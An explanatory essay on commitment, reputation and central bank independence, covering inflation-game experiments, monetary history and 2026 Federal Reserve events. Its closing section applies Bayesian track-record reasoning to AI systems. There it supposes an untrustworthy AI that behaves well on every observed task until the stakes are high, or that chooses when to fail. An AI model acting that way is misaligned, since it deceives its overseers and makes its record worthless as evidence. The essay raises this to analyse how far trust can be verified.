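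Under discretion, Container 1 began each round with between 120 and 160 units of water, 140 on average, and Container 2 was empty. Each forecaster guessed how much water Container 2 would hold at the end of the round, and the computer added their average guess to Container 1. The policymaker saw the result and moved up to 80 units from Container 1 to Container 2. A random extra amount, 20 units on average, also flowed across, so the forecasters couldn't tell exactly how much the policymaker had moved.

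The policymaker scored best if Container 1 ended at 120 and Container 2 at 40. Forecasters scored best by guessing correctly. If the policymaker moved more water than the forecasters expected, Container 1 ended below its usual 140, just as surprise inflation pushes unemployment below its natural rate. In the equilibrium of a one-round game, Container 2 ends with 80 units on average, twice the target.

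After each round there was a 5/6 chance of another, so a game lasted six rounds on average. When a game ended, the computer formed new groups and picked new policymakers at random. A typical session had about six games and 34 rounds, and players earned about $37.50.

In theory, that was long enough for reputation to work. Under the scoring formula, a policymaker facing forecasts of 40 gains most by aiming for about 53, which earns 533 extra points. If forecasters then expected 80 for just one round, the policymaker would lose 1,600 points, or 1,333 allowing for the chance that the game ends first. A policymaker whose choices were visible would therefore do better to stay at 40. Duffy and Heinemann chose the 5/6 chance of the game continuing so that the best outcome would be an equilibrium of the repeated game.

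The experiment had seven versions. Six involved 480 students in Berlin and Pittsburgh, and the committee version involved 56 students in Irvine, California. The table shows welfare, which is the policymaker's score as a share of the best possible outcome, for roughly the first and last 15 rounds of a session.

| Version | What was different | Mean inflation | Welfare, early rounds | Welfare, late rounds |
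|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The policymaker chose first and forecasters saw the choice | 45.1 | 87% | 92% |
| Discretion | The basic game | 74.8 | 65% | 64% |
| Announcements | The policymaker first stated a non-binding intention | 69.4 | 91% | 73% |
| Transparent policy | Forecasters learned the policymaker's choice after each round | 78.6 | 70% | 61% |
| Announcements and transparent policy | Both of these changes | 77.9 | 71% | 63% |
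| Transparent shocks | Forecasters knew the starting level of Container 1 | 74.8 | 68% | 65% |
| Committees | Three policymakers decided together | 66.8 | 78% | 84% |

Policymakers who could commit came close to the target of 40. In every other version, average inflation was much nearer to 80. Inflation was no lower when policy was transparent, even though transparency should have made low inflation easier to sustain by letting forecasters see who had caused a bad result.

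In the early rounds with announcements, welfare was as high as under commitment, but mainly because policymakers announced low inflation, forecasters partly believed them, and policymakers then chose higher inflation than they had announced. Forecasters underestimated inflation by about 10 units on average, which brought unemployment down to 129. Over time forecasters paid less attention to the announcements, inflation rose, and most of the welfare gain disappeared. Announcements influenced forecasts only half as much when forecasters could check them afterwards.

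Unemployment varied more under discretion than under commitment, even though discretion's usual advantage is a steadier economy. This happened because policymakers reacted to shocks in the right direction but too weakly, and each new policymaker brought a different strategy. Unemployment would have varied less if they had moved the same amount of water every round. The design also gave flexibility little value. Responding perfectly to shocks was worth 178 points a round compared with the best committed policy, while the inflation bias took away 1,600. With larger shocks, a policymaker who had earned trust would have had a bigger advantage over one bound by a commitment.

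### Why restraint did not pay

In Barro and Gordon's model, expected inflation jumps after a single breach. Rogoff doubted that real people's expectations would do this, and those of the students in Duffy and Heinemann's experiment did not. Duffy and Heinemann estimated that under discretion, 10 extra units of inflation raised the next round's forecasts by only about 2 units, so the policymaker lost very little by breaking trust.

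It also meant that policymakers gained little trust by keeping inflation low. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that if a policymaker had held inflation at 40 every round, forecasts would have fallen only to about 63. Ignoring random shocks, the policymaker would then have earned about 2,300 points a round, compared with 3,600 in the high-inflation equilibrium. As in the one-period model, when the public expected high inflation, keeping it low was worse for the policymaker than letting it rise.

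These estimates come from games in which inflation was usually far above 40, so forecasters might have responded more strongly to a long period of restraint. One of the eight committees came close to the best outcome, but the others behaved much like single policymakers.

### Taxing a peasant's harvest

Van Huyck, Battalio and Walters (1995), in *Commitment Versus Discretion in the Peasant-Dictator Game*, tested a simpler version of the problem of taxing savings. A peasant decides how many beans to eat and how many to plant, and a dictator taxes the harvest. A dictator who can commit announces a tax just low enough to make planting worthwhile. Without commitment, the dictator chooses the tax after planting and does best to take everything, so the peasant should plant nothing. The experiment found that commitment significantly increased efficiency.

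In a later study (2001), they let the same peasant and dictator meet repeatedly, again with a 5/6 chance of another round. Duffy reports in *Macroeconomics*, a survey of laboratory research, that the results generally fell between those under commitment and those under one-round discretion. Reputation was therefore a partial substitute for commitment, and it worked better when planting earned a higher return.

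The return on planting affects how well reputation can restrain the dictator. The experimenters kept the value of a full harvest at $1. If beans double in value when planted, an honest dictator can take 50 cents a round and could gain another 50 cents by seizing the whole harvest. Losing the peasant's trust for good would soon cost more than that. If planting earns only 25 percent, an honest dictator can take 20 cents a round and could gain another 80 cents by seizing the harvest. Even a permanent loss of trust then deters the dictator only if the chance of another round is at least 0.8, just below the 5/6 in the experiment.

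The peasant's decision is also easier than a forecaster's. A peasant who has been robbed can stop planting and be sure of keeping the beans. In the water game, each of the four forecasters had to guess what the policymaker would do and how much the other three would raise their forecasts.

### An experiment in which most groups did well

Some economists, including Alan Blinder and Bennett McCallum, have argued that a central bank can "just do it", meaning that it can overcome time inconsistency simply by choosing the best inflation rate. In *Laboratory Experiments with an Expectational Phillips Curve*, Arifovic and Sargent (2003) tested whether undergraduates would choose that rate. One student set inflation, subject to random errors, and three to five others forecast it. The best inflation rate was zero, and the one-period equilibrium was 5 percent.

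In nine of twelve sessions, inflation started near 5 percent, the policymaker gradually brought it close to zero, and forecasts followed it down. In four of those nine, inflation temporarily rose back to near its original level. Still, about three quarters of the groups approached the best outcome without commitment, compared with one committee in eight in the water game.

Duffy and Heinemann think the order of moves may explain the difference. Their policymakers saw each round's forecasts before acting, so they knew when low forecasts made surprise inflation profitable. Arifovic and Sargent's policymakers learned the forecasts only after acting, so they couldn't respond to unusually low ones and had to guess whether inflation would come as a surprise. Duffy and Heinemann regard their arrangement as more realistic because central banks consult surveys and market forecasts before setting policy.

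The order of moves doesn't fully remove the temptation, though, because after ten rounds of forecasts near zero, a policymaker can be fairly sure that the next ones will be near zero too. Arifovic and Sargent's experiment also differed from Duffy and Heinemann's in other ways that favoured low inflation. Arifovic and Sargent's forecasters knew neither how the economy worked nor what the policymaker wanted, so they had to rely on past inflation. Duffy and Heinemann's forecasters knew the policymaker's scoring formula and could work out the temptation from it.

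Arifovic and Sargent's games also lasted much longer. Each round had a 98 percent chance of being followed by another, up to a limit of 100, and the same student remained policymaker throughout. When forecasts follow past inflation, disinflation keeps unemployment high until forecasts come down, and the benefits arrive only later. A policymaker who expects forty more rounds has time to benefit, but one who expects six may not. An experiment that changed only the order of moves could show how much of the difference that order explains.

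### Students, short games and new policymakers

These students spent two or three hours on a neutrally worded task about moving water, whereas central bankers know the theory of time inconsistency and have careers at stake. The neutral wording probably weakened any sense that breaking a promise was wrong. Duffy and Heinemann argue that comparisons between versions of a game should hold outside the laboratory even if the exact inflation rates don't. Their argument seems reasonable for the large gap between commitment and discretion, but less so for the claim that real central bankers could not learn to do better.

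A 5/6 chance of another round corresponds to a discount rate of 20 percent per round, which is high if a round represents a year. Impatience alone can't explain the result, because one round of full distrust would have deterred cheating at any discount factor above 1/3. Six rounds gave players little time to settle on shared expectations, which is a more serious problem than the high discount rate.

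Turnover made this harder because each new policymaker faced a newly formed group, and forecasters could not carry their trust or distrust of one person into the next game. A real central bank, by contrast, keeps its name, staff and published record when its governor leaves. The committees, whose members stayed together for the whole session, produced lower inflation and the steadiest results. But they also discussed their decisions and gained more experience than other policymakers, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences helped.

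Commitment in the laboratory was also perfect, because the experimenters made the policymaker choose first. A central bank law is weaker, because a government can ignore or repeal it. The gap between 45 and 75 therefore measures the benefit of unbreakable commitment in this game, and a real law would probably achieve less.

### How people judge a record

Other experiments use games like Kreps and Wilson's, in which some players may be committed to good behaviour. In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter varied the number of competitors a player faced. Players generally built reputations and profited from them, but some did not respond to the incentive as the theory predicted.

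The public also judges a record imperfectly. McMahon and Rholes (2023), in *Building Central Bank Credibility*, showed online participants in the United States three years of a central bank's inflation forecasts next to the actual figures. Participants made their own forecast of inflation, saw the bank's new one, and could then revise theirs. They trusted an accurate bank more, but gave too much weight to its latest results. This bias was stronger when the bank's accuracy had recently worsened than when it had improved, so the bank could lose credibility more easily than rebuild it.

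That experiment concerns a reputation for accurate forecasting, and a bank may forecast badly without breaking a promise. But if people judge promises the same way, a few years of high inflation caused by bad luck could undo much of the reputation a bank had built through a long good record.

### Delegation when a firm can repair its name

An organisation that can win back trust after a scandal has less incentive to avoid one. In *Governance, Reputation, Crises and Recovery*, Noe, Rebello and Rietz (2026) tested whether handing control to a hired manager restores that incentive. Business students at the University of Iowa played firms and customers in two-period games. A firm could use a safe method, which always made a good product, or a cheaper one, which saved 60 francs (the experiment's currency) but made a worthless product 95 percent of the time. Customers could not see which method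 a firm used and knew only that a certain share of firms could use only the safe one.

After making a worthless product, the firm could reform, with a one-in-ten chance of becoming reliable. An owner who ran the firm stayed on and kept whatever it could still earn, while a manager lost the job, a bonus, and any chance to cut costs in the second period.

Suppose only one firm in eight is committed to the safe method. An owner who cheats saves 60 francs now and loses only about 38 later, because the reformed firm can still sell its product. A manager who cheats also saves 60 but loses about 86. The table shows how often players with a choice used the safe method in the second half of each session.

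| Who ran the firm | One firm in eight committed | One firm in four committed |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, no chance of reform | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Owner, reform possible | 48.7% | 58.4% |
| Manager, reform possible | 71.4% | 66.0% |

When few firms were committed, the chance to reform made owners much less reliable, and delegating to a manager restored most of the lost reliability. When more firms were committed, customers would pay more for a good record, so even an owner had enough to lose, and the differences in reliability were not statistically significant. Both results fit the theory, although it predicted that owners who could reform would choose the safe method 80 percent of the time when few firms were committed, and that players would choose it every time in all other cases.

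Customers were also more forgiving than the theory predicted. When a firm had cheated and tried to reform, they offered about 270 to 290 francs for its next product, which had an expected value of 145. They offered only about 100 if the firm had not been able to reform.

Noe and colleagues chose a suitable bonus for the manager instead of having a participant play the owner and choose it. The experiment therefore tests what a well-designed contract can do, not whether owners would offer one. They ran only two sessions of each version, and their statistical tests treat repeated choices by the same students as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

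For monetary policy, the result suggests a benefit of delegation that doesn't depend on the official disliking inflation more than the government does. A government that breaks its promise can appoint a new governor, announce a fresh start and recover some of the public's trust. A governor who would be dismissed for the breach gains nothing from that recovery, so has more reason to keep the promise. This works only if the government wants low inflation when it decides whether to dismiss the governor. If it wanted surprise inflation, it might reward the governor instead.

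### Minimum standards that reduced good behaviour

A government might also impose a minimum standard and rely on trust for everything above it. *Trust, Reciprocity and Rules* (Rietz, Schniter and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a game that each pair of students played only once. An investor could send any part of $10 to a trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount, and the trustee decided how much to return. In some versions, the trustee had to return at least 10, 20 or 30 percent of the tripled amount.

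| Minimum return | Median return | Trustees who returned only the minimum | Average share of the $10 invested | Average investor profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 17% | 55% | −14% |
| 10% | 10% | 57% | 46% | −33% |
| 20% | 27.5% | 42% | 53% | −9% |
| 30% | 36% | 38% | 78% | +15% |

Without a required minimum, most trustees returned a substantial amount. When they had to return at least 10 percent, the typical trustee returned exactly 10 percent. Under that rule, investors sent less and lost a larger share of what they sent than they did without a minimum. Only the 30 percent minimum left them better off, because it guaranteed them 90 cents of every dollar they sent.

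Rietz and colleagues conclude that trust never recovered, even when investment did. But they measure trust by the amount an investor could lose, which a strict rule reduces automatically. Under the 30 percent minimum, an investor who sent the whole $10 could lose only $1, so the measure would have fallen even if investors had trusted trustees as much as before. The fall in what trustees chose to return above the minimum is better evidence, at least for the 10 percent rule, because trustees could still return the 35 percent that was typical without a minimum.

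Each version had only 20 to 24 pairs. Partners never met again, so nobody had a reputation to protect. The weak rule crowded out the trustees' willingness to repay trust without further gain to themselves. Repeated play might preserve some of that behaviour, since a trustee who returned only the minimum would risk receiving less next time.

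## What monetary history shows about reputation without independence

A laboratory experiment can compare a group that plays with commitment to one that plays without it. Monetary history is harder to interpret because countries' laws, governments and luck change at the same time, but two patterns would still be informative. If reputation can hold inflation down by itself, some countries should have kept inflation low for years while politicians controlled the central bank. If delegation makes promises easier to believe, countries with independent central banks should have lost less output when they reduced inflation, because part of that loss comes from people doubting that the policy will last.

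### American inflation from 1969 to 2005

The law governing the Federal Reserve changed little between the late 1960s and 2005, so a change in legal independence can't explain why inflation varied so much over that period. Consumer prices rose by more than 10 percent in 1974 and again around 1980, but by about 3 percent a year on average in the 1990s.

King and Lu (2021), in *The Rise, Fall and Stabilization of U.S. Inflation*, start from the mistakes of professional forecasters. Until about 1980, inflation was usually higher than forecasters had expected one quarter earlier, and afterwards it was usually lower. King and Lu suggest that forecasters understood the economy but were unsure which type of policymaker they faced. In their account, an uncommitted policymaker kept surprising forecasters with high inflation in the 1970s, and a committed one did so with low inflation in the 1980s.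 Many economists instead take such long runs of errors as a sign that forecasters were using the wrong model of the economy.

King and Lu test this with inflation forecasts for one quarter ahead and three quarters ahead. In their model, both forecasts depend on the policymaker's reputation and on temporary price shocks, such as a jump in oil prices. Shocks fade, so they affect the nearer forecast more. If forecasters expected 8 percent inflation next quarter and 5 percent two quarters later, a temporary shock would explain much of the difference. If they expected 8 percent at both dates, low trust in the policymaker would be the more likely cause. Because there are two forecasts and only two unknowns, King and Lu can work out the policymaker's reputation in every quarter.

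They then calculate the inflation each type of policymaker would have aimed for, without using actual inflation, and compare the results with what happened. The table shows the average difference in percentage points.

| Period | Actual inflation minus an uncommitted policymaker's aim | Actual inflation minus a committed policymaker's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1981 | +0.13 | +1.5 |
| From 1981 | −1.0 | +0.02 |

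Reputation, measured as the probability that the policymaker is committed, fell from 0.7 in 1968 to 0.1 at the start of 1981, then rose above 0.9 by 2005. It fell slowly because committed and uncommitted policymakers act much alike while people trust them. The price shocks of the 1970s sped up the decline.

King and Lu also recalculate both policies with reputation fixed at its average of 0.6. Even with the same shocks and changes of policymaker, the model fails to reproduce most of the high inflation of the 1970s and the disinflation that followed. In another calculation, a single committed policymaker whom everybody trusts faces the same shocks throughout. Intended inflation rises to only about 4 percent in the 1970s, and the policymaker then brings it below the long-run target of 1.5 percent, with falling prices in 1975 and 1976.

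This fit is partly built in. Expected inflation in the model lies between the two types' aims, so inflation above the forecast tends to be closer to the uncommitted type's aim. Dividing history into an uncommitted period and a committed one therefore partly restates whether inflation was above or below the forecast. King and Lu also chose some parameters to match the peak of inflation, and they placed the break in 1981 after seeing the whole record. In Giorgio Primiceri's rival account, the policymakers were the ones learning how the economy worked.

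Paul Volcker, the Fed chairman who led the disinflation, announced new operating procedures in October 1979, but King and Lu date the break to the start of Ronald Reagan's presidency. They write of a "policymaker" instead of a central banker because presidents may also have shaped the result. Their account doesn't depend on a new law, so it's an example of inflation falling and trust returning without any increase in legal independence.

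King and Lu's work is weaker evidence that the fear of losing trust restrains policymakers, because their uncommitted policymaker cares only about the current quarter and so has no such fear. They attribute low inflation after 1981 to policymakers who could commit, but do not settle what held them to their commitments.

### How long a central bank can deviate

A central bank sometimes has good reason to let inflation rise for a while, for example to protect jobs after an oil shock. In *Constrained Discretion and Central Bank Transparency*, Bianchi and Melosi study how long people will tolerate this. In their model, the bank alternates between actively stabilising inflation and giving it less weight. Long-run expectations stay anchored if the bank gives inflation less weight only briefly. If it continues, people become more pessimistic about future policy and less certain about inflation.

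The bank's reputation determines how quickly the pessimism grows. Suppose a brief deviation has a 30 percent chance of ending each quarter, and a lasting one has a 3 percent chance. If people initially think that 5 percent of deviations are lasting, they will put the probability that an ongoing deviation is lasting at 16 percent after a year and 42 percent after two. If they trust the bank more and start at 1 percent, those probabilities are only 4 and 12 percent. It takes about three and a half years for people to think a lasting deviation more likely than a brief one at the more trusted bank, compared with a little over two years at the other.

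Bianchi and Melosi fitted their model to American data and found that the Fed benefited from a strong reputation and had considerable freedom to respond to inflationary shocks. They also found that greater transparency would improve welfare, because people would not have to guess how long a deviation would last if the bank could credibly tell them.

### Independence and inflation across countries

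The best-known evidence for delegation comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), in which Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared measures of central banks' legal independence with average inflation in sixteen rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, had inflation of about 3 percent. Spain, Italy and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent ones, had inflation of 7 percent or more. Alesina and Summers found no matching difference in growth or unemployment, so independence seemed to lower inflation without worsening either.

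The inflation-bias model predicts this pattern, since discretion raises inflation without creating lasting jobs. But the sample has only sixteen countries, and some fit the pattern badly. Belgium's central bank scored far below the Fed on independence, yet Belgium and the United States had nearly the same average inflation, about 4 percent.

The causes of the correlation are also disputed. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that low inflation and independence both come from political support, especially from a financial sector that opposes inflation and can defend the central bank. On this view, a country that copied Germany's central bank law without its politics would not get Germany's low inflation. Many German voters came from families that had lost their savings in the 1920s, and their dislike of inflation could also have led to both low inflation and independence. Causation might also run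 the other way, because a government that doesn't want surprise inflation gives up little by making the central bank independent.

Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron's *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997) found that legal independence had little power to explain inflation after controlling for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade, political stability and public debt. Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti had found in 1992 that the wording of the law was a poor guide to inflation in developing countries, and that how often governments replaced central bank governors was a better one. Governments that broke their promises about money often seem to have broken promises about the central bank too, as McCallum's objection to delegation would suggest.

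### Why disinflation was no cheaper

A second test avoids some of these problems by measuring how much output a country loses when its central bank brings inflation down. Economists use the sacrifice ratio, which is the percentage of one year's output lost for each percentage point by which inflation falls. If a country loses 6 percent of a year's output while reducing inflation from 8 percent to 4, the ratio is 1.5. The ratio should be lower for a bank that people trust.

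In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer found no sign that central bank independence reduced the output lost during disinflation. If anything, countries with more independent central banks lost more output for each point of disinflation. Posen compared disinflations in seventeen rich countries in *Central Bank Independence and Disinflationary Credibility* (1998) and similarly found that those under independent central banks were no quicker and lost no less output.

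Part of the theory could still hold if trust also affects how wages are set. Where people have long trusted the central bank, they sign longer wage contracts and are less likely to link wages to prices. Wages then adjust slowly when policy changes, so disinflation causes a larger loss of output even if people believe in it. Trust could therefore both reduce and increase that loss. This explanation is plausible, but it means the sacrifice ratio isn't a clear measure of how much people trusted policymakers.

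Taken at face value, the result counts against both delegation and reputation. Wage-setters didn't treat a law as proof that a disinflation would continue, so delegation didn't let central banks avoid a period of lost output while they convinced people. Germany's Bundesbank had one of the best records in the world as well as strong legal protection, but neither prevented its disinflations from causing recessions. Independence may help more with keeping inflation low than with bringing it down.

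### Three countries

Britain comes closest to a test in which the law changed and little else did. After the pound fell out of the European exchange rate mechanism in September 1992, the government adopted an inflation target of 1 to 4 percent. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, still set interest rates. To make the target more credible, the government let the Bank of England publish its own inflation forecasts and later released the minutes of the Chancellor's monthly meetings with the Bank's governor. Inflation on the targeted measure averaged about 2.8 percent from 1993 to 1997, so elected politicians kept inflation low for several years without an independent central bank.

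Investors were not convinced that this would last. The gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds suggested that investors expected long-run inflation of around 4 percent. On 6 May 1997, five days after winning an election, the new Labour government announced that the Bank would set interest rates itself. Expected long-run inflation fell by about half a percentage point within weeks and kept falling over the next two years. Actual inflation hardly changed, averaging about 2.4 percent from 1998 to 2003.

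Bond investors therefore seem to have valued the law because they expected it to keep inflation low under later governments. Four and a half years of low inflation had shown that two Chancellors would keep prices stable under the incentives they faced, but this was little evidence of how a Chancellor would act in 2007. The fall in bond yields doesn't measure expectations alone, since investors also pay for protection against inflation risk, and part of the fall may reflect relief about the new government in general. But it suggests that a law can immediately add credibility to a good record, whereas the disinflating central banks Posen studied had to earn trust while inflation was still high.

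Japan provides stronger evidence that reputation alone can work. Under a wartime law of 1942, the finance ministry supervised the Bank of Japan and the government could dismiss its governor. Inflation exceeded 20 percent in 1974. The authorities brought it down over the following decade, and it averaged about 1.5 percent from 1983 to 1997 under the same law. Few independent central banks did better. A new law made the Bank independent in April 1998, shortly before deflation became a bigger problem than inflation.

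Two features of Japan fit the theory of repeated games. The Liberal Democratic Party governed continuously from 1955 to 1993, so it could expect to suffer the later effects of any surprise inflation. Japanese unions and firms also negotiated most wages every spring, so a surprise could benefit the government for only about a year before wages caught up. In the Barro–Gordon model, a patient government and quick adjustment both reduce the lowest inflation rate that the government can credibly promise. This explanation calls for caution, because the party was just as secure in 1973 and 1974, when inflation got out of control. Perhaps the government learned from this how much inflation would hurt it.

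Turkey's 2001 law granting the central bank independence gave little protection once the president decided to ignore its purpose. After the law was passed, inflation fell from nearly 70 percent at the end of 2001 to below 10 percent three years later. Between July 2019 and March 2021, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three governors, the last of them two days after he had raised rates. Between September 2021 and the end of that year, the bank cut its main rate from 19 to 14 percent, although inflation was rising. Inflation reached 85 percent in October 2022.

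After the election of May 2023, Erdoğan appointed new economic officials, and Turkey's central bank raised its policy rate from 8.5 percent to 50 percent in nine months. Inflation was still above 30 percent at the end of 2025. Erdoğan had dismissed earlier governors and could dismiss their successors too, which gave people good reason to wait before lowering their inflation expectations.

### The inflation surge of 2021 to 2023

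The Fed entered 2021 with the reputation it had built since the 1980s. Inflation then rose far above its 2 percent target, and the Fed didn't begin raising interest rates until March 2022. King and Lu attribute the public's loss of trust in the 1970s to the combination of shocks and a slow response.

Long-run expectations moved much less this time. *Three Stylized Facts About Inflation Expectations During the 2021-23 Inflation Surge* (Armantier, Koşar and colleagues, 2026) uses a monthly survey of American households. From 2014 to 2021, the median household expected inflation of about 2.8 percent at every horizon. By June 2022, expectations for the year ahead had risen by more than 4 percentage points. Expectations three years ahead rose by at most 1.7 points, and those five years ahead stayed mostly stable.

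Either a strong reputation or a belief that the causes of inflation were temporary would produce this pattern. Households attributed the surge to shortages of labour and supplies, which they expected to pass. The share expecting prices to fall in the medium and long run also rose sharply. Some people apparently thought prices would return to their old level, which is different from trusting the Fed to keep inflation at 2 percent. The median can therefore stay stable even when people disagree a good deal. Armantier and colleagues argue that existing models of how people form expectations do not easily explain their findings.

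### The Federal Reserve under pressure

President Trump has pressured the Fed in several ways besides trying to remove Lisa Cook. Sherman reports that he wants much lower interest rates, partly to lower the government's borrowing costs. While the Supreme Court was considering Cook's case, the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, and subpoenaed the central bank. It ended the investigation in late April 2026, which cleared the way for the Senate to confirm Trump's choice, Kevin Warsh, as chairman. Trump had threatened to fire Powell if he didn't also leave the board, but Powell stayed on as a governor. If Trump could replace Cook, his appointees would hold a majority of the board's seven seats.

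The Supreme Court's ruling in June protected Cook for the moment. The court recognised that the Fed has a measure of independence without saying how much (Rugaber, 2026, *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means*), and it didn't decide whether the allegations against Cook would be cause for dismissal. A three-member White House committee is considering that question. According to ABC News, its members are Trump's chief economic adviser, his choice to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and his pick for Labor Secretary. The committee has warned Cook that it may draw adverse conclusions if she doesn't attend its hearing, dated 14 December in Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

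Inflation was rising again during the dispute, partly because a conflict with Iran had pushed up energy prices. In early July, the Fed's preferred measure stood at 4.1 percent, or 3.4 percent without food and energy (Curran and Saraiva, 2026, *Warsh says inflation risks are down, vows price stability*). In August, Warsh spoke of "65 months of elevated inflation" (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh finally threw Wall Street some crumbs on what he's thinking*). That is a long time by Bianchi and Melosi's reasoning, but the Fed didn't tolerate high inflation throughout, since it raised its main interest rate from near zero to above 5 percent in 2022 and 2023.

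Warsh had promised price stability since taking office, but a chairman who intended to do what the president wanted could have made the same promise. On 16 September the Fed raised its rate by a quarter of a point, the first increase in more than three years, and Warsh suggested that more might follow. CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026) reports that investors had expected the increase but not such a firm message. In late October the Fed declined to cut rates before the midterm elections (Ewall-Wice, *Trump Suffers Blow as Fed Blows Off Interest Rate Cut*, 2026).

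### Did the Fed's record hold expectations steady?

The most favourable evidence comes from financial markets. Taerin Kim and Ulate (2026), in *Are Inflation Expectations Currently Well Anchored?*, measure how investors' long-run inflation expectations respond to surprises in monetary policy. An unexpected rise in interest rates lowers these expectations if investors doubt that inflation will return to the target, because it reassures them, but has no effect if they are already sure. The response has varied in strength since 1999 and has moved towards zero since 2022, which suggests that expectations are increasingly well anchored.

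A weak response shows that investors are confident, but not what inflation rate they expect. They could be sure that the Fed will accept 3 percent indefinitely. Surveys of the level of expected inflation are therefore a useful check. The table shows American households' median expectations, in percent, from the University of Michigan's monthly survey.

| Month in 2026 | Next year | Long run |
|---|---|---|
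| August | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| September | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| October (preliminary) | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| December (preliminary) | 3.5 | 3.2 |

The August and September figures come from Xinhua's *U.S. consumer sentiment slips in September, inflation expectations rise* (2026), the October figures from the University of Michigan Surveys of Consumers' *Preliminary Results for October 2026* (2026), and the December figures from the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's *密歇根12月消費者信心指數初值 高預期* (2026). The long-run figure ranged from 2.8 to 3.2 percent in 2024. In the summer of 2026 it was 3.3 percent for three months in a row. It rose a little further in the autumn and was back to 3.2 percent in December.

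Doubts about the Fed's independence probably didn't cause much of this movement. Cook's position was no more secure in December than in October, yet inflation expectations fell. In September, the survey's director linked consumers' concerns to fuel prices and trade tensions. Expectations for the next year also moved much more than long-run expectations, which fits a temporary shock better than a loss of trust in the Fed.

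Other surveys are less reassuring. *Inflation expectations high but steady in key Fed survey* (Campbell, 2026) reported that households in September expected inflation of 3 percent or more for at least the next five years. The Cleveland Fed (2026) found that business leaders' expectations rose in the fourth quarter. NABE's *Economic Policy Survey* (2026) polled 151 economists just before the September rate increase. Nearly 95 percent thought inflation would not reach 2 percent before the second half of 2027, and nearly half thought monetary policy was too loose, the largest share in four years. These answers suggest that people expect a slow return to the target, not that they expect the Fed to give it up.

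Long-run inflation expectations have held fairly steady while the Fed's independence was in doubt, and its record since the 1980s plausibly explains part of this. The record can't explain all of it, because the Fed's legal protection never failed completely. Cook kept her seat and her vote, Powell stayed on the board, and the Supreme Court wrote that "the appearance of independence is key to the Federal Reserve's design". Investors who trusted the courts would have had the same steady expectations as those who trusted the Fed's record.

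The September rate increase may also have helped, because a chairman who wanted to please the president would have been reluctant to raise rates seven weeks before an election. The decision was therefore better evidence about Warsh than his earlier promises. Inherited trust also has limits. King and Lu assume that a new policymaker starts with nine tenths of the predecessor's reputation plus one percentage point, so a reputation of 0.9 becomes 0.82. On that assumption, a new chairman begins with most of the institution's reputation but could lose it, as the policymakers of the 1970s did.

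The hearing on 14 December could provide a cleaner test. If Trump then removed Cook and appointed a majority of the board, the Fed's protection from political pressure would suddenly weaken while its record stayed the same. Bond prices over the following days would show how much investors' confidence had depended on the law, much as British bond prices did when the law changed in the other direction in May 1997.

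## Trusting AI systems by their track record

People who let an AI system act without supervision can rely on its good record, or they can limit what it is able to do regardless of its record. This choice is like the one between trusting a finance minister and making the central bank independent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes part of this comparison by listing economic policy alongside treaties and contracts as areas where credible commitments help when trust is hard to establish. Applying Barro and Gordon's model or Barro's to AI systems goes further and is an inference.

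An AI system's reputation can serve as evidence or as an incentive. A clean record may be evidence that the system is trustworthy. The prospect of losing trust may also give somebody, such as the developer, a reason to keep the system behaving well, but only if they expect to benefit from being trusted later. A record can be good evidence even if the system itself has no such incentive, and a developer can have a strong incentive before its system has any record.

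### What a clean record proves

Suppose people think there is a 0.10 probability that a new AI system is trustworthy, meaning that it would never deliberately misuse a task. It then completes 500 tasks without misconduct. How far this should raise their confidence depends on how an untrustworthy system would have behaved. If it would behave well on a share g of its tasks, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is gⁿ, and Bayes' rule gives

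belief after n clean tasks = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × gⁿ)

| How often an untrustworthy system behaves well | After 100 clean tasks | After 500 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of tasks | 0.23 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 99.9% of tasks | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| 99.99% of tasks | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Always, until the stakes are high | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If misconduct is ten times rarer, people need a record ten times longer to reach the same confidence. In the last row, no record is long enough, because both kinds of system behave identically on every task anyone has seen. The public in Barro's 1986 model is in the same position while an uncommitted policymaker imitates a committed one. This parallel is an inference, though the updating rule is the same in both cases.

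The starting belief matters less. Someone who started at 0.01 instead of 0.10 would need only about 240 more clean tasks to reach the same confidence in the first row. So people who disagree widely about a new system can still come to agree, as long as they agree on how often a bad one would slip.

The table also assumes that a trustworthy system never fails, so a single failure would prove a system untrustworthy. In practice, trustworthy systems sometimes fail by accident. If a trustworthy system fails on 0.1 percent of tasks and an untrustworthy one on 1 percent, one failure divides the odds that a system is trustworthy by ten, and it takes about 250 tasks without a failure to restore them.

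### Failures that nobody intends

Many failures involve no strategy, as when a system misreads a photograph, and a track record can put an upper bound on their rate. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, people can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This bound is 0.6 percent after 500 trials and one in a million after about three million.

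The bound holds only if each trial has the same chance of failure, independently of the others, and future tasks resemble past ones. New software, new users or a new kind of task can make the old count irrelevant. The bound also doesn't protect against a system that chooses when to fail.

### Prescriptions in Utah

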